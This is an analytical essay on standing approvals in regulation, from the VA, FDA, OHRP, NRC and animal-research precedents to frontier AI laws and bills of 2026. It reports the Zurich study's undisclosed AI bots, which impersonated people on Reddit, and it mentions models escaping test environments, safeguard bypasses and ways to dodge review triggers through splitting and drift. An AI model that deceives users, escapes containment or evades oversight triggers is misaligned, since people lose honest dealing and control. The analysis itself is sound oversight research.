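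The VA disputed how bad the results were. In January 2010 it applied different criteria for a medical event and asked to withdraw about three-quarters of its reports. The NRC refused because those criteria didn't match its regulations. *VA responds to NRC report on brachytherapy violations* (Keen, 2010) quotes a VA official who wrote that expert reviews had found no overall increase in adverse outcomes. A wrong dose doesn't always injure the patient, and the NRC's task group admitted that the agency had given hospitals "little to no guidance" on how to comply with many of its medical rules. Still, a hospital that gets the dose wrong in more than 80% of its treatments isn't in control of them, even if no patient is harmed.

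Delegation's share of the blame is less clear, because the NRC also missed the errors during the first year, when it regulated the hospital directly. Having the NRC approve each treatment in advance would not have helped much, since many of the plans may have been sound and the seeds put in the wrong place. The hospital needed someone to measure the result of each treatment and stop when one was wrong. An AI laboratory with a standing approval needs the same check, because a reviewer can't tell from a training plan what the finished model will do.

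The department-wide license made the problem spread further. NRC inspectors later found apparent violations involving 11 other veterans' hospitals. The agency fined the department $227,500 over Philadelphia and proposed a further $39,000 fine because the department had failed to recognize similar problems elsewhere (NRC, 2010). An NRC spokeswoman told The Daily Pennsylvanian that the department had carried out the required inspections but "failed to identify specific violations" (*NRC inspects brachytherapy programs in 12 VA hospitals*, 2010). The NRC kept the arrangement, however, and the department still held the license in October 2022, when NRC inspectors made one of their biennial visits.

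### Appraising software companies instead of products

The FDA's precertification pilot is the closest precedent in software. The FDA normally reviews a medical device before a company may sell it, unless the device's risk is low enough for an exemption. Because software companies may update a product every few weeks, the agency proposed in 2017 to assess the company first. If a company showed it could build and monitor software well, its products would get a faster review, and some lower-risk products would need no review.

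More than 100 companies volunteered, and in September 2017 the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency planned to assess companies on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a proactive culture. In return for lighter review, companies would share data on how their products performed after release.

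Precertification is a more demanding idea than the Federalwide Assurance, because officials would have examined how a company works instead of accepting a promise. It also delegates more, since some products from a precertified company would have reached patients without anyone outside the company reviewing them first, while an IRB still reviews each protocol under an assurance.

The pilot never replaced the FDA's normal review because the agency had no legal power to do so. Instead, the FDA had to test the new process alongside the old one. Pear's treatment for insomnia, for example, went through both. In 2018, three US senators questioned whether the FDA had the authority to run such a program at all.

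In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it couldn't put the program into practice under existing law. It had been able to try the approach on only a few products. The program relied on monitoring, but the agency couldn't make the nine companies hand over information that the law didn't already require. The FDA thought fast-changing devices might benefit from a new approach to regulation, but said that Congress would have to authorize it. Congress has not created a precertification program. In December 2022, it gave the agency clear but narrower authority to approve plans for future changes to a particular device.

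The pilot ended because of legal limits and a lack of data, so it didn't show whether good companies reliably make safe software or whether appraising companies works. A supporter of standing approval can fairly say that the idea hasn't failed a real test, but after five years with nine willing companies, the FDA had no good evidence that its appraisals could predict which products would be safe.

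An appraisal can go out of date too. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, and Pear filed for bankruptcy in 2023. An investigator who looked at either company's culture in 2017 would have learned little about who would be checking its software in 2023. AI companies change at least as quickly, so an approval based on an organization's quality should probably lapse when the organization's owners or the people who run its safety work change. Outside checks on AI developers' own safety frameworks can go out of date in the same way.

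### Stopping everything at Johns Hopkins

If an organization breaks its promise, the regulator can withdraw its approval. OHRP did this to Johns Hopkins University in July 2001. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked as a technician at a Hopkins asthma center, had volunteered for a study of how the lungs keep airways open. On May 4 she inhaled hexamethonium, a blood pressure drug that the FDA no longer approved for any use. Her lungs failed, and she died on June 2.

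Although Hopkins had a valid assurance the whole time, OHRP found problems in both the study and the system that had approved it. The researchers and the IRB had missed published reports linking the drug to lung damage, and the researchers had not promptly reported an earlier volunteer's cough. OHRP also found that the IRB didn't individually discuss most of the protocols it approved at its meetings.

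On July 19, OHRP suspended the assurance that covered most of the university's medical research. Nearly all federally supported research on people stopped, except for participants who would be worse off if their treatment ended. According to news reports, the suspension affected roughly 2,400 studies. Hopkins protested that it was unnecessary and submitted a plan to fix its reviews. OHRP lifted the general suspension on July 22, but many studies had to go back to an IRB before they could resume, so the interruption lasted much longer for some researchers.

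OHRP stopped thousands of studies because of one death and the way one university ran its IRB meetings. Stopping them all was partly justified, because if an IRB hasn't properly discussed most of its protocols, nobody can be confident that the other studies are safe, even the well-run ones. But the suspension also affected people who had done nothing wrong, as did the CDC's suspension of all select agent research at Texas A&M.

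### Is the penalty too severe to use?

A regulator that can only do nothing or stop everything will usually do nothing. A full halt delays treatments, wastes public money and angers a powerful institution, so officials will save it for scandals. Institutions know this and can expect to get away with smaller failures. OHRP's halt lasted three days, which seems a short time to repair a system that had been skipping discussions for years. This may suggest that OHRP couldn't keep the halt going for long.

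A smaller penalty can be a stronger deterrent if it is more likely to be imposed. Suppose a full halt would cost a university $10 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, far less than the salary of another IRB administrator. If the regulator could instead suspend a single department at a cost of $1 million, and did so once every 20 years on average, the expected cost would be $50,000 a year, five times as much.

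Defenders of the full halt reply that university presidents fear headlines, lost grants and a halt like the one at Hopkins, so the threat may change what they do even if the regulator rarely carries it out. Hopkins did produce a plan within days and later expanded its review system. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that regulators can rely mostly on persuasion and mild penalties if everyone knows they have a severe one in reserve.

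This is partly right, but the history doesn't fit it very well. In May 1999 OHRP's predecessor suspended research at Duke University Medical Center for about four days, also because of weaknesses in its review system. Every large medical school in the country heard about it, yet two years later the IRB at Hopkins was still approving most protocols without discussing them individually. The threat of suspension may have improved other universities, and nobody can count the deaths it prevented, but it didn't work at Hopkins, one of the country's largest medical research institutions.

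The response to the Philadelphia case offers a better model. The hospital's director suspended only the implant program, and other cancer treatment continued. According to the NRC, the VA then agreed with the agency to suspend the implant program at any VA hospital where 20% or more of treatments were medical events, and to inspect each program before it could restart. By March 2010, three other hospitals had suspended their programs. Officials knew in advance what would trigger a suspension, how much work it would stop, and what the hospital had to do to resume.

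A regulator could also let the research continue but withdraw the standing approval and require case review of every experiment. For a busy AI laboratory, this would be almost the same as a halt. With 1,000 hours a month and six hours for each full review, the board at the invented laboratory could approve about 167 experiments, or roughly 8% of the usual number. It would be better to remove one team or one kind of experiment from the approval. If those made up 5% of the laboratory's work, the board would have 100 extra experiments to review each month, which would take 600 hours. That would still be a serious penalty, and the regulator could realistically use it more than once a decade.

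## Changes after approval and the triggers for a new review

Researchers rarely carry out their work exactly as proposed. They want a different dose, a new data set or a larger model, and someone has to decide whether the old approval still covers the work. The fourth premise of standing approval is that someone revises the approval when the work changes. The approval saves hardly any time if every change goes back to the board, but it soon stops matching the actual work if no change does.

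Review systems can sort changes into three kinds. Researchers may make some changes without further approval. Others need a quick check by a named person, who compares the request with limits the reviewers set earlier. The rest need an amendment, which the reviewers must approve before the change takes effect.

### Changes a veterinarian can clear

US rules on animal research contain all three kinds. Each institution has an animal care and use committee, which approves animal experiments much as an IRB approves studies of people. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) allows the committee to approve policies in advance, such as a list of drugs, and a veterinarian to clear changes that fit them.

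| Kind of change | Examples | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed outright | Using fewer animals than approved | Nobody |
| Quick check | A different anesthetic or test substance; more frequent procedures; another accepted method of euthanasia | A veterinarian whom the committee has authorized |
| Amendment | A new species, new aims, a new lead researcher, more pain, or surgery that the animal now has to survive | The full committee or a member it designates |

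The veterinarian only confirms that the committee's policy suits these animals in this situation, and doesn't review the experiment again. A request outside the policy must go to the committee. The veterinarian may also refer any other request, for any reason. This partly makes up for the weakness of written triggers, because someone who knows animals may still notice a hazard that the committee forgot when it wrote the policy.

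The Forsyth Institute's *Veterinary Verification of Significant Changes* (2015) lets the consulting veterinarian approve changes to injection sites, doses and compounds, which used to require an amendment. The decision is recorded. William & Mary's *Veterinary Verification & Consultation (VVC)* gives speed and less paperwork as reasons for a similar policy, and says it should also improve researchers' compliance. That is plausible, since a researcher who can get an answer quickly has less reason to make the change without telling anyone.

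A quick check before full review could save a lot of time. In the invented laboratory, the triggers sent 117 experiments a month to full review, and 99 of them were harmless. If a named person spent 15 minutes on each experiment and cleared 50 of the harmless ones, the checks would take 29 hours a month and save 300 hours of full review. But if that person also cleared one dangerous experiment a month by mistake, the number of dangerous experiments that went ahead would rise from 2.9 to about 3.9 a month.

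The boundary between the categories can be hard to draw. Changes to the number of procedures are on the veterinarian's list, while changes that cause more pain are on the committee's, and taking blood twice a week instead of once might be both. The committee can settle this by setting a maximum number of blood samples in its policy. Allowing "one more than the current number" would be a mistake, because a researcher could use that rule to add another sample every month.

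### Changes at a nuclear plant

Nuclear operators make many of these decisions themselves under 10 CFR 50.59. Every licensed reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out when the operator may depart from that report without asking the NRC.

The operator first checks whether a modification is a "change" under this rule, meaning that it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that it works. A test counts only if it uses equipment outside the limits in the report or in a way that conflicts with the report's analyses.

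If the rule applies, the operator checks whether the plan would require a change to the technical specifications, which are part of the license. That always needs an amendment. The operator then works through eight criteria, and needs an amendment if the change or test would do any of these things:

- increase the frequency of a known type of accident more than minimally
- increase the likelihood of a known malfunction in safety equipment more than minimally
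- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that supports the plant's design or safety case

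If none of these applies, the operator may go ahead but must record why no amendment was necessary. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a short description of each change and test, with a summary of the evaluation.

The criteria about new accidents and new results are especially interesting for AI because they send work to the regulator even if no one listed the hazard in advance. Engineers can apply them because the safety report already lists the analyzed accidents. An AI laboratory would have to write such a list before its researchers could tell whether a danger was new.

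"More than minimal" is less precise. The NRC adopted the present criteria in 1999 after operators applied the earlier ones inconsistently, according to its proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal, which NRC (2026) announced on July 1, would let operators use calculated risks to show that an increase is minimal.

The proposal would also let operators change some methods of analysis without approval, provided the NRC had approved their process for testing whether a model is credible. The NRC would then review the process instead of the model. But the NRC doesn't think one general process would work for every kind of reactor and analysis, so it would approve a tailored process for each method. An AI company that wants a regulator to approve its evaluation process once, for everything it trains, is asking for a much broader approval than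 operators would get under this proposal.

### Agreeing on software updates in advance

In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve plans for future changes to a device, known as predetermined change control plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a maker generally has to file a supplement before changing an approved device, but doesn't have to if the change follows an authorized plan and the device remains safe and effective.

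The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August of that year and follows an edition from December 2024. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out, it also explains when a modification still needs a new application. Both editions describe a plan with the same three parts, which FDA (2024) sets out in detail:

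- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends, how often it expects to make them, and whether software will make them automatically. The FDA recommends including only a limited number.
- The **modification protocol** says how the maker will manage its data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how the maker will reduce the risks.

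In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive-care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan calls for retraining the model on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original's. The maker retrains the model as planned and the model passes the planned tests, so the maker can record what it did and then release the update without a new application.

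In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, though nobody set out to build that ability. The maker wants to add prediction to the device's stated uses. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the new use falls outside it and the maker needs a new application.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker tests it differently. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, and needs a new application for that reason alone. Departing from a plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", so the company may not sell it across state lines.

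Few device makers use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say that unidentified barriers remain. One barrier may be that a company has to know what it wants to change before it can write a plan. This would be easy for a laboratory that retrains the same model on fresh data every month, but a team of agents that picks each experiment after seeing the last one's results could not describe its changes in advance.

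### The persuasion experiment on Reddit

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich asked the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debates about values. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, one of the project's four studies would put chatbots into online forums, including some on Reddit. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow all of the platform's rules.

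The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). It took place on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Ho (2025) puts the forum's membership at 3.8 million. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reports that the bots received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, about one for every 13.

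The users didn't know they were in an experiment, and the moderators hadn't agreed to one. Some bots claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes how a separate AI model read people's old posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the bots could tailor their arguments. In their instructions to this model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

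In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators said that the committee had authorized "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalized ones after the review without consulting the committee. Retraction Watch found it unclear whether the committee's advice had led the researchers to change their approach.

When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment, they admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologized. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes them as writing that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had read each comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo, and decided not to publish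 the results.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but objected to researchers manipulating members. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". Reddit banned the accounts, and Lee said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

The university's position shifted over a few days. In its first reply to the moderators, the university said the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and did not justify suppressing the results. A spokesperson then told 404 Media that the university would investigate, and that the committee planned stricter reviews and would consult online communities before such experiments. The spokesperson also said the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal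 force, and that the researchers were responsible for their own project.

If the moderators are right about the switch, the study should have gone back to the committee, because an argument based on a stranger's guessed ethnicity and politics uses personal information that a general argument about values doesn't need.

An amendment rule might not have helped much here, though. The committee had already identified the study as risky and told the researchers to follow Reddit's rules, but they broke those rules anyway. Sending the change back to the committee would have produced another recommendation. Bots using only the original arguments would still have deceived people about who was talking to them. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when researchers are free to ignore a committee's answer than of whether a committee can spot a dangerous study.

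The researchers checked all 1,783 comments, which is very close to per-experiment review. But they were checking their own work, and they were looking for harmful comments. Someone can approve every comment on that basis without asking whether the study is still the one the committee reviewed.

### Splitting and drift

The reported switch at Zurich was a single step that an outsider could have recognized. Reviewers have more trouble with changes that come in pieces. Splitting is dividing an experiment that needs review into parts too small to trigger it. Drift is a series of small steps, each within the rules, that add up to a change reviewers would have wanted to see.

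An approval might require board review for any training run over 1,000 GPU hours. A team that wants a 2,400-hour run could split it into three 800-hour runs, each starting from the model saved at the end of the previous one. This would produce the same model without any run exceeding the limit. The team may have a good reason to do this, since engineers often stop and restart long runs.

Drift can happen without anyone planning it. If an approval lets a team increase the compute in its runs by up to 10% at a time without asking, a team that increases it by 9% every week is always within the rule. Its runs will be nearly twice as large after eight weeks, ten times as large after 27, and 88 times as large after a year.

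How far the work can drift depends on the baseline, the version that reviewers compare each change with. Under 50.59, the baseline is the safety report plus any changes the operator has made since its last update. This helps because the operator has to consider the plant as it is now, including how a new change might interact with an old one. But the next "minimal" increase also starts from a higher level.

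The FDA's intensive care software example uses the original device as the baseline. If the allowed loss of sensitivity were two percentage points and the maker compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 20 points. Comparing every update with the original limits the total loss to two points. Similarly, when a company seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one that has a change plan, it must use the version from before the planned changes. It can use a modified version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

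An AI laboratory should probably use both baselines. Its researchers would judge the safety of a new experiment using everything they know about the current model, but measure the total change from the last version a reviewer approved. Otherwise a team could reset its own baseline with each change, without a reviewer's approval.

### Limits that add up

Reviewers can limit total risk as well as the risk each change adds. The NRC's 2026 proposal does this with core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor's core. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, a single change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor each year, and the total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000.

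A ceiling like this can allow a large increase in risk. A plant that began at 1 in 100,000 could make almost 180 changes just under the single-change limit before reaching the ceiling, when its calculated risk would be ten times as high. The operator would also have to preserve the plant's safety margins and backup protections. But it would have to return to the NRC much sooner if the limit applied to the increase since the last review instead of the total.

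Cumulative limits also make splitting harder. If runs that continue from the same saved model count as one, the three 800-hour runs add up to 2,400 hours and go to the board. This method wouldn't catch a team that tested ten ideas in ten separate small models and then combined them in one modest-sized run.

AI reviewers also have no measure like core damage frequency to add up. They can add GPU hours, but a short training run on dangerous data may matter more than a month of work on arithmetic. A cumulative limit therefore guards reasonably well against gradual growth but poorly against a sudden change in what the researchers are working on.

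### Expiration dates and registers

An expiration date forces someone to review an approval again even if no trigger has been met. Animal care committees must review their advance policies at least every three years. That may be often enough for a list of anesthetics, but if an AI team's runs grew 9% a week, they would triple in three months, so even a quarterly renewal would allow a lot of growth between reviews.

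Approval of an AI research program could instead expire after a set amount of work, such as 5,000 experiments or a doubling of compute, or on a set date if that comes first. The hypothetical laboratory would reach 5,000 experiments in ten weeks. Busier teams would then return to the board more often, as they should. But renewal achieves little if the board only confirms the names on a form, as OHRP mostly does with institutional assurances.

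The board can't judge how far the work has moved since approval unless someone has kept a register of what the researchers ran. The nuclear rule handles this well because operators must record the changes they did not send to the NRC, with their reasons. Most offices keep files on the requests they received, so they have no record of a change that researchers wrongly decided not to submit.

Operators keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends and records of tests for five years. The NRC inspection manual section *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) explains which changes need a recorded evaluation.

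Machine learning teams could keep most of a register automatically. The software that assigns jobs to computers already tracks who started each job and which machines it used, and engineers could add the starting model, the data and any earlier run that the job continued. An inspector could then see, for example, that three small runs were parts of one larger run.

The written reasons are harder, because nobody is going to write an evaluation for each of the 115 jobs that Zhou and colleagues' agents submitted in a day. A team could write one for each study, and another whenever it changed the data, the starting model or the purpose. A register also helps only if someone reads it in time. The Zurich researchers evidently had a full record of their comments, but the moderators learned of them only after the experiment was over.

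### Surprising results

Unlike these remedies, which all deal with what researchers do, a duty to report surprising results deals with what they find. That may matter more in AI research, because the same training run can turn out to be harmless or alarming.

The intensive care example shows how such a duty can be too narrow. The maker has to go back to the FDA because it wants to advertise the new ability to predict instability, as a company that sells devices usually will. A research team has nothing to advertise, and could record an unexpected ability in its notes without reporting it. Its duty to report would have to begin when it finds the ability, as such a duty does under the July 2026 federal policy on dangerous biology.

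Researchers also need a way to tell which results are surprising, or they will decide afterward that they expected them. They could write down a range for each important test score before a run and report any result outside it. If the invented laboratory predicted one score for each of its 2,000 monthly experiments, using ranges that should contain the result 95% of the time, about 100 results would fall outside by chance, and full reviews of those would take 600 hours. With wider ranges that should contain 99.9% of results, only about two would fall outside by chance, but the laboratory would miss some real surprises.

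The reporting rule should be stricter for scores on listed dangerous tasks, such as planning a cyberattack. The team should report any noticeable improvement, even if it could be due to chance.

### Who decides whether a trigger was met

Any of these rules can fail if the person who applies it would rather not find a trigger.

| Case | Who decides first | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The operator | The NRC, from written evaluations and a report at least every 24 months |
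| Animal research | A veterinarian, once the researcher asks | The committee, from the record of the consultation |
| AI medical devices | The maker | The FDA, if the maker asks, files a new application or comes under investigation |
| The Zurich experiment | Apparently the researchers | The university, which investigated afterwards |

Only the animal rule assigns the decision to someone who isn't running the project. The veterinarian may work for the same institution and feel some pressure to be helpful, but doesn't need the experiment to succeed. The researcher still has to notice that a change needs checking and ask the veterinarian.

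Nuclear operators have an interest in avoiding license amendments, and the 2026 proposal would leave more to their judgment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly supports the proposal, but warns that it gives operators little guidance on deciding whether a change keeps enough safety margin. NRC staff currently check those judgments when they review risk-based license amendments. The committee wants the staff to focus on them in early audits of what it calls "licensee self-approvals", and to adjust the guidance if they find problems. This is sensible advice for any new standing approval, because people will misunderstand the triggers most often in the first few months.

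An AI laboratory could split the decision between software and a named person outside the team. Software can stop a job that exceeds a compute limit or uses data from an unapproved source, regardless of deadline pressure. The named person can decide whether a new purpose fits the approved scope. The agent or researcher who proposed the experiment should supply the facts but shouldn't have the final say on either question.

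Someone also has to decide what happens when it isn't clear whether a change needs a new review. The veterinarian can send a doubtful case to the committee, and the FDA strongly encourages manufacturers to get in touch if they think a departure from their plan is too small to matter. An agent ready to launch a job at three in the morning can't call anyone, so a doubtful job would have to wait until someone arrived at work, while the agent did something else. The delay would matter very little if such jobs were rare. If 50 were waiting every morning, the laboratory would need to rewrite the scope.

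## What frontier AI laws and bills approve: frameworks, models and releases

Frontier AI laws cover the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that build them. In deciding what to approve, legislators had much the same options as hospitals and biology laboratories, and they have mostly chosen large units: a company's safety framework, a finished model, or the release of a model to the public.

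The laws also differ in the role they give outsiders. Some only require the company to publish a document. Others require an outsider to check the company's work, and a few proposals would stop the company from going ahead until somebody approves. Required approval is the only one of the three that an IRB member would recognize as review, and it is still the rarest as of December 2026.

### Frameworks that companies publish

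California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the company tests its models for severe risks and how it limits those risks. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a safety framework.

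The risks in question are catastrophic. California defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The state laws count only harm from a single incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The same amount of damage done by a model through thousands of small frauds would probably not count.

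The rules here apply to the organization, and no official approves anything. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, but the state cannot reject a framework for being weak. A company could commit only to testing for biological risks "as appropriate" and follow its framework by doing whatever testing it considers appropriate.

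A framework is much more detailed than a university's institutional assurance. But the assurance commits the university to having an IRB review its nonexempt protocols, while a framework commits the company only to whatever internal review the company chose to describe.

Companies can also change their frameworks. Under SB 53, a company that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If a new model is about to exceed a limit in the framework, the company can raise the limit, much as the doctor in Philadelphia rewrote the treatment order. Unlike in the Philadelphia case, anyone can compare the two versions of the framework and complain, so a company that cares about its reputation may hesitate to raise the limit.

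SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, usually every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Those summaries are the part of the law closest to research, since a company's researchers usually work with a model long before customers do.

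*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes signs of a consensus on published frameworks, even though the federal government had opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Such frameworks likely appeal to legislators because they cost the state little and don't require it to hire people who can tell a good framework from a bad one.

### A report on each model in Europe

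The European Union adds a second unit. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A company that signs gives its framework to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. It also sends a separate report on each covered model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the tests, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company usually has to let independent evaluators test the model too. Neither the evaluators nor the AI Office has to approve the model before its release.

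The code lets a company skip the independent evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

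This is close to an umbrella protocol for models, and it handles drift sensibly. A reference model must have been through the full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code came out. If model B skipped the full assessment because it was similar to model A, the company therefore can't exempt model C for being similar to B. The quick tests are the weak point, because a model may have gained an ability that none of them measures.

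The code also applies before release. Companies set points in a model's development, for example after a certain amount of training compute, at which they run lighter evaluations. These points are triggers like those in standing approvals, except that the company both chooses them and evaluates the model.

### How Washington began clearing releases

The US began reviewing individual releases quickly and without a new statute. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

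In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before public release. The day before, reports had appeared that the administration was considering some form of clearance for new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated similar agreements from 2024.

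President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order created a voluntary process for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Mills also reports that in the same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Seeing this happen to a competitor may make other companies feel some pressure to cooperate.

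Under the new process, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, and the government later cleared it for wider release. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that requires approval before release as formalizing what the administration was already doing. The United States thus has something close to release approval in practice, although the order governing the process rules out requiring it.

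Critics object that the government hasn't stated its criteria for review. This is a serious problem even if every decision so far has been right, because an AI company preparing a release can't tell which test result would delay it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. Biologists, by contrast, can look up which experiments need federal approval in the NIH guidelines. Unstated criteria also make standing approval impossible, because no one can specify which future models resemble the ones that passed.

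Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping some of the tests secret. If a company knew the exact cyberattack tasks, it could train a model to fail them or to pass whatever check came with them. But the government could publish which kinds of ability it tests, and what level would concern it, without publishing the tasks.

Review at release also comes late, because the company's own staff may already have used the model for months, including to write code and run experiments. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm inside the company. The administration has started to look beyond releases. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

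### Three bills in Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration in early December, and none has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What the reviewer looks at | Who does the checking | When |
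|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer's framework, governance and handling of risk | Private auditors; licensed verification organizations for the largest developers | Yearly audits and continuing assessments |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model | Independent verification organizations | Before release, which needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Each model, and possibly how fast the company's AI improves | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment |

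Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Rep. Lori Trahan and others. The bill would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers all its frontier models. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. As in California, the company would write the framework, but the regulator would set minimum requirements for its contents.

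Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. BillTrack50 explains that the July bill would have overridden state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

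Such a bill can become outdated as training methods improve. The July text counts a model as a frontier model if the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. The regulator must review this threshold at least every two years and may raise it but not lower it. Allowing only increases makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But if researchers find a way to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, the regulator would need Congress to lower the threshold.

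Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, takes the opposite approach by creating a full licensing system, in which a company would need approval for each advanced model before releasing it. This is case review of whole models, similar to how the FDA normally treats a new medical device. The bill would also give the current informal process a basis in law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organizations to do the checking.

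The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published it first as an outline and then as a discussion draft. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even to their own employees. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs objects that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

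Most US meat inspectors couldn't judge a plant's safety plan, and evaluators inside an AI company would need more expertise than those inspectors had. The government would have to recruit evaluators at government salaries from the same small group of people that AI companies want to hire.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal with the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

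A limit on inputs works like the scope of a standing approval for the whole company. Suppose the regulator let a company increase its research computing by 20% a year. The company could run any experiments it liked within that total, and it couldn't evade the limit by splitting up large runs. But a company short of compute might cut its safety research first and keep running a small, dangerous experiment.

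Limits on capability growth address people's worries more directly than limits on compute, but they are harder to follow. A company knows how much compute a training run will use before starting it, but can find out how capable the model is only by training it. If the model is too capable, the company has already broken the limit, and the regulator would have to say what happens next, for instance that nobody may use the model until it has been tested.

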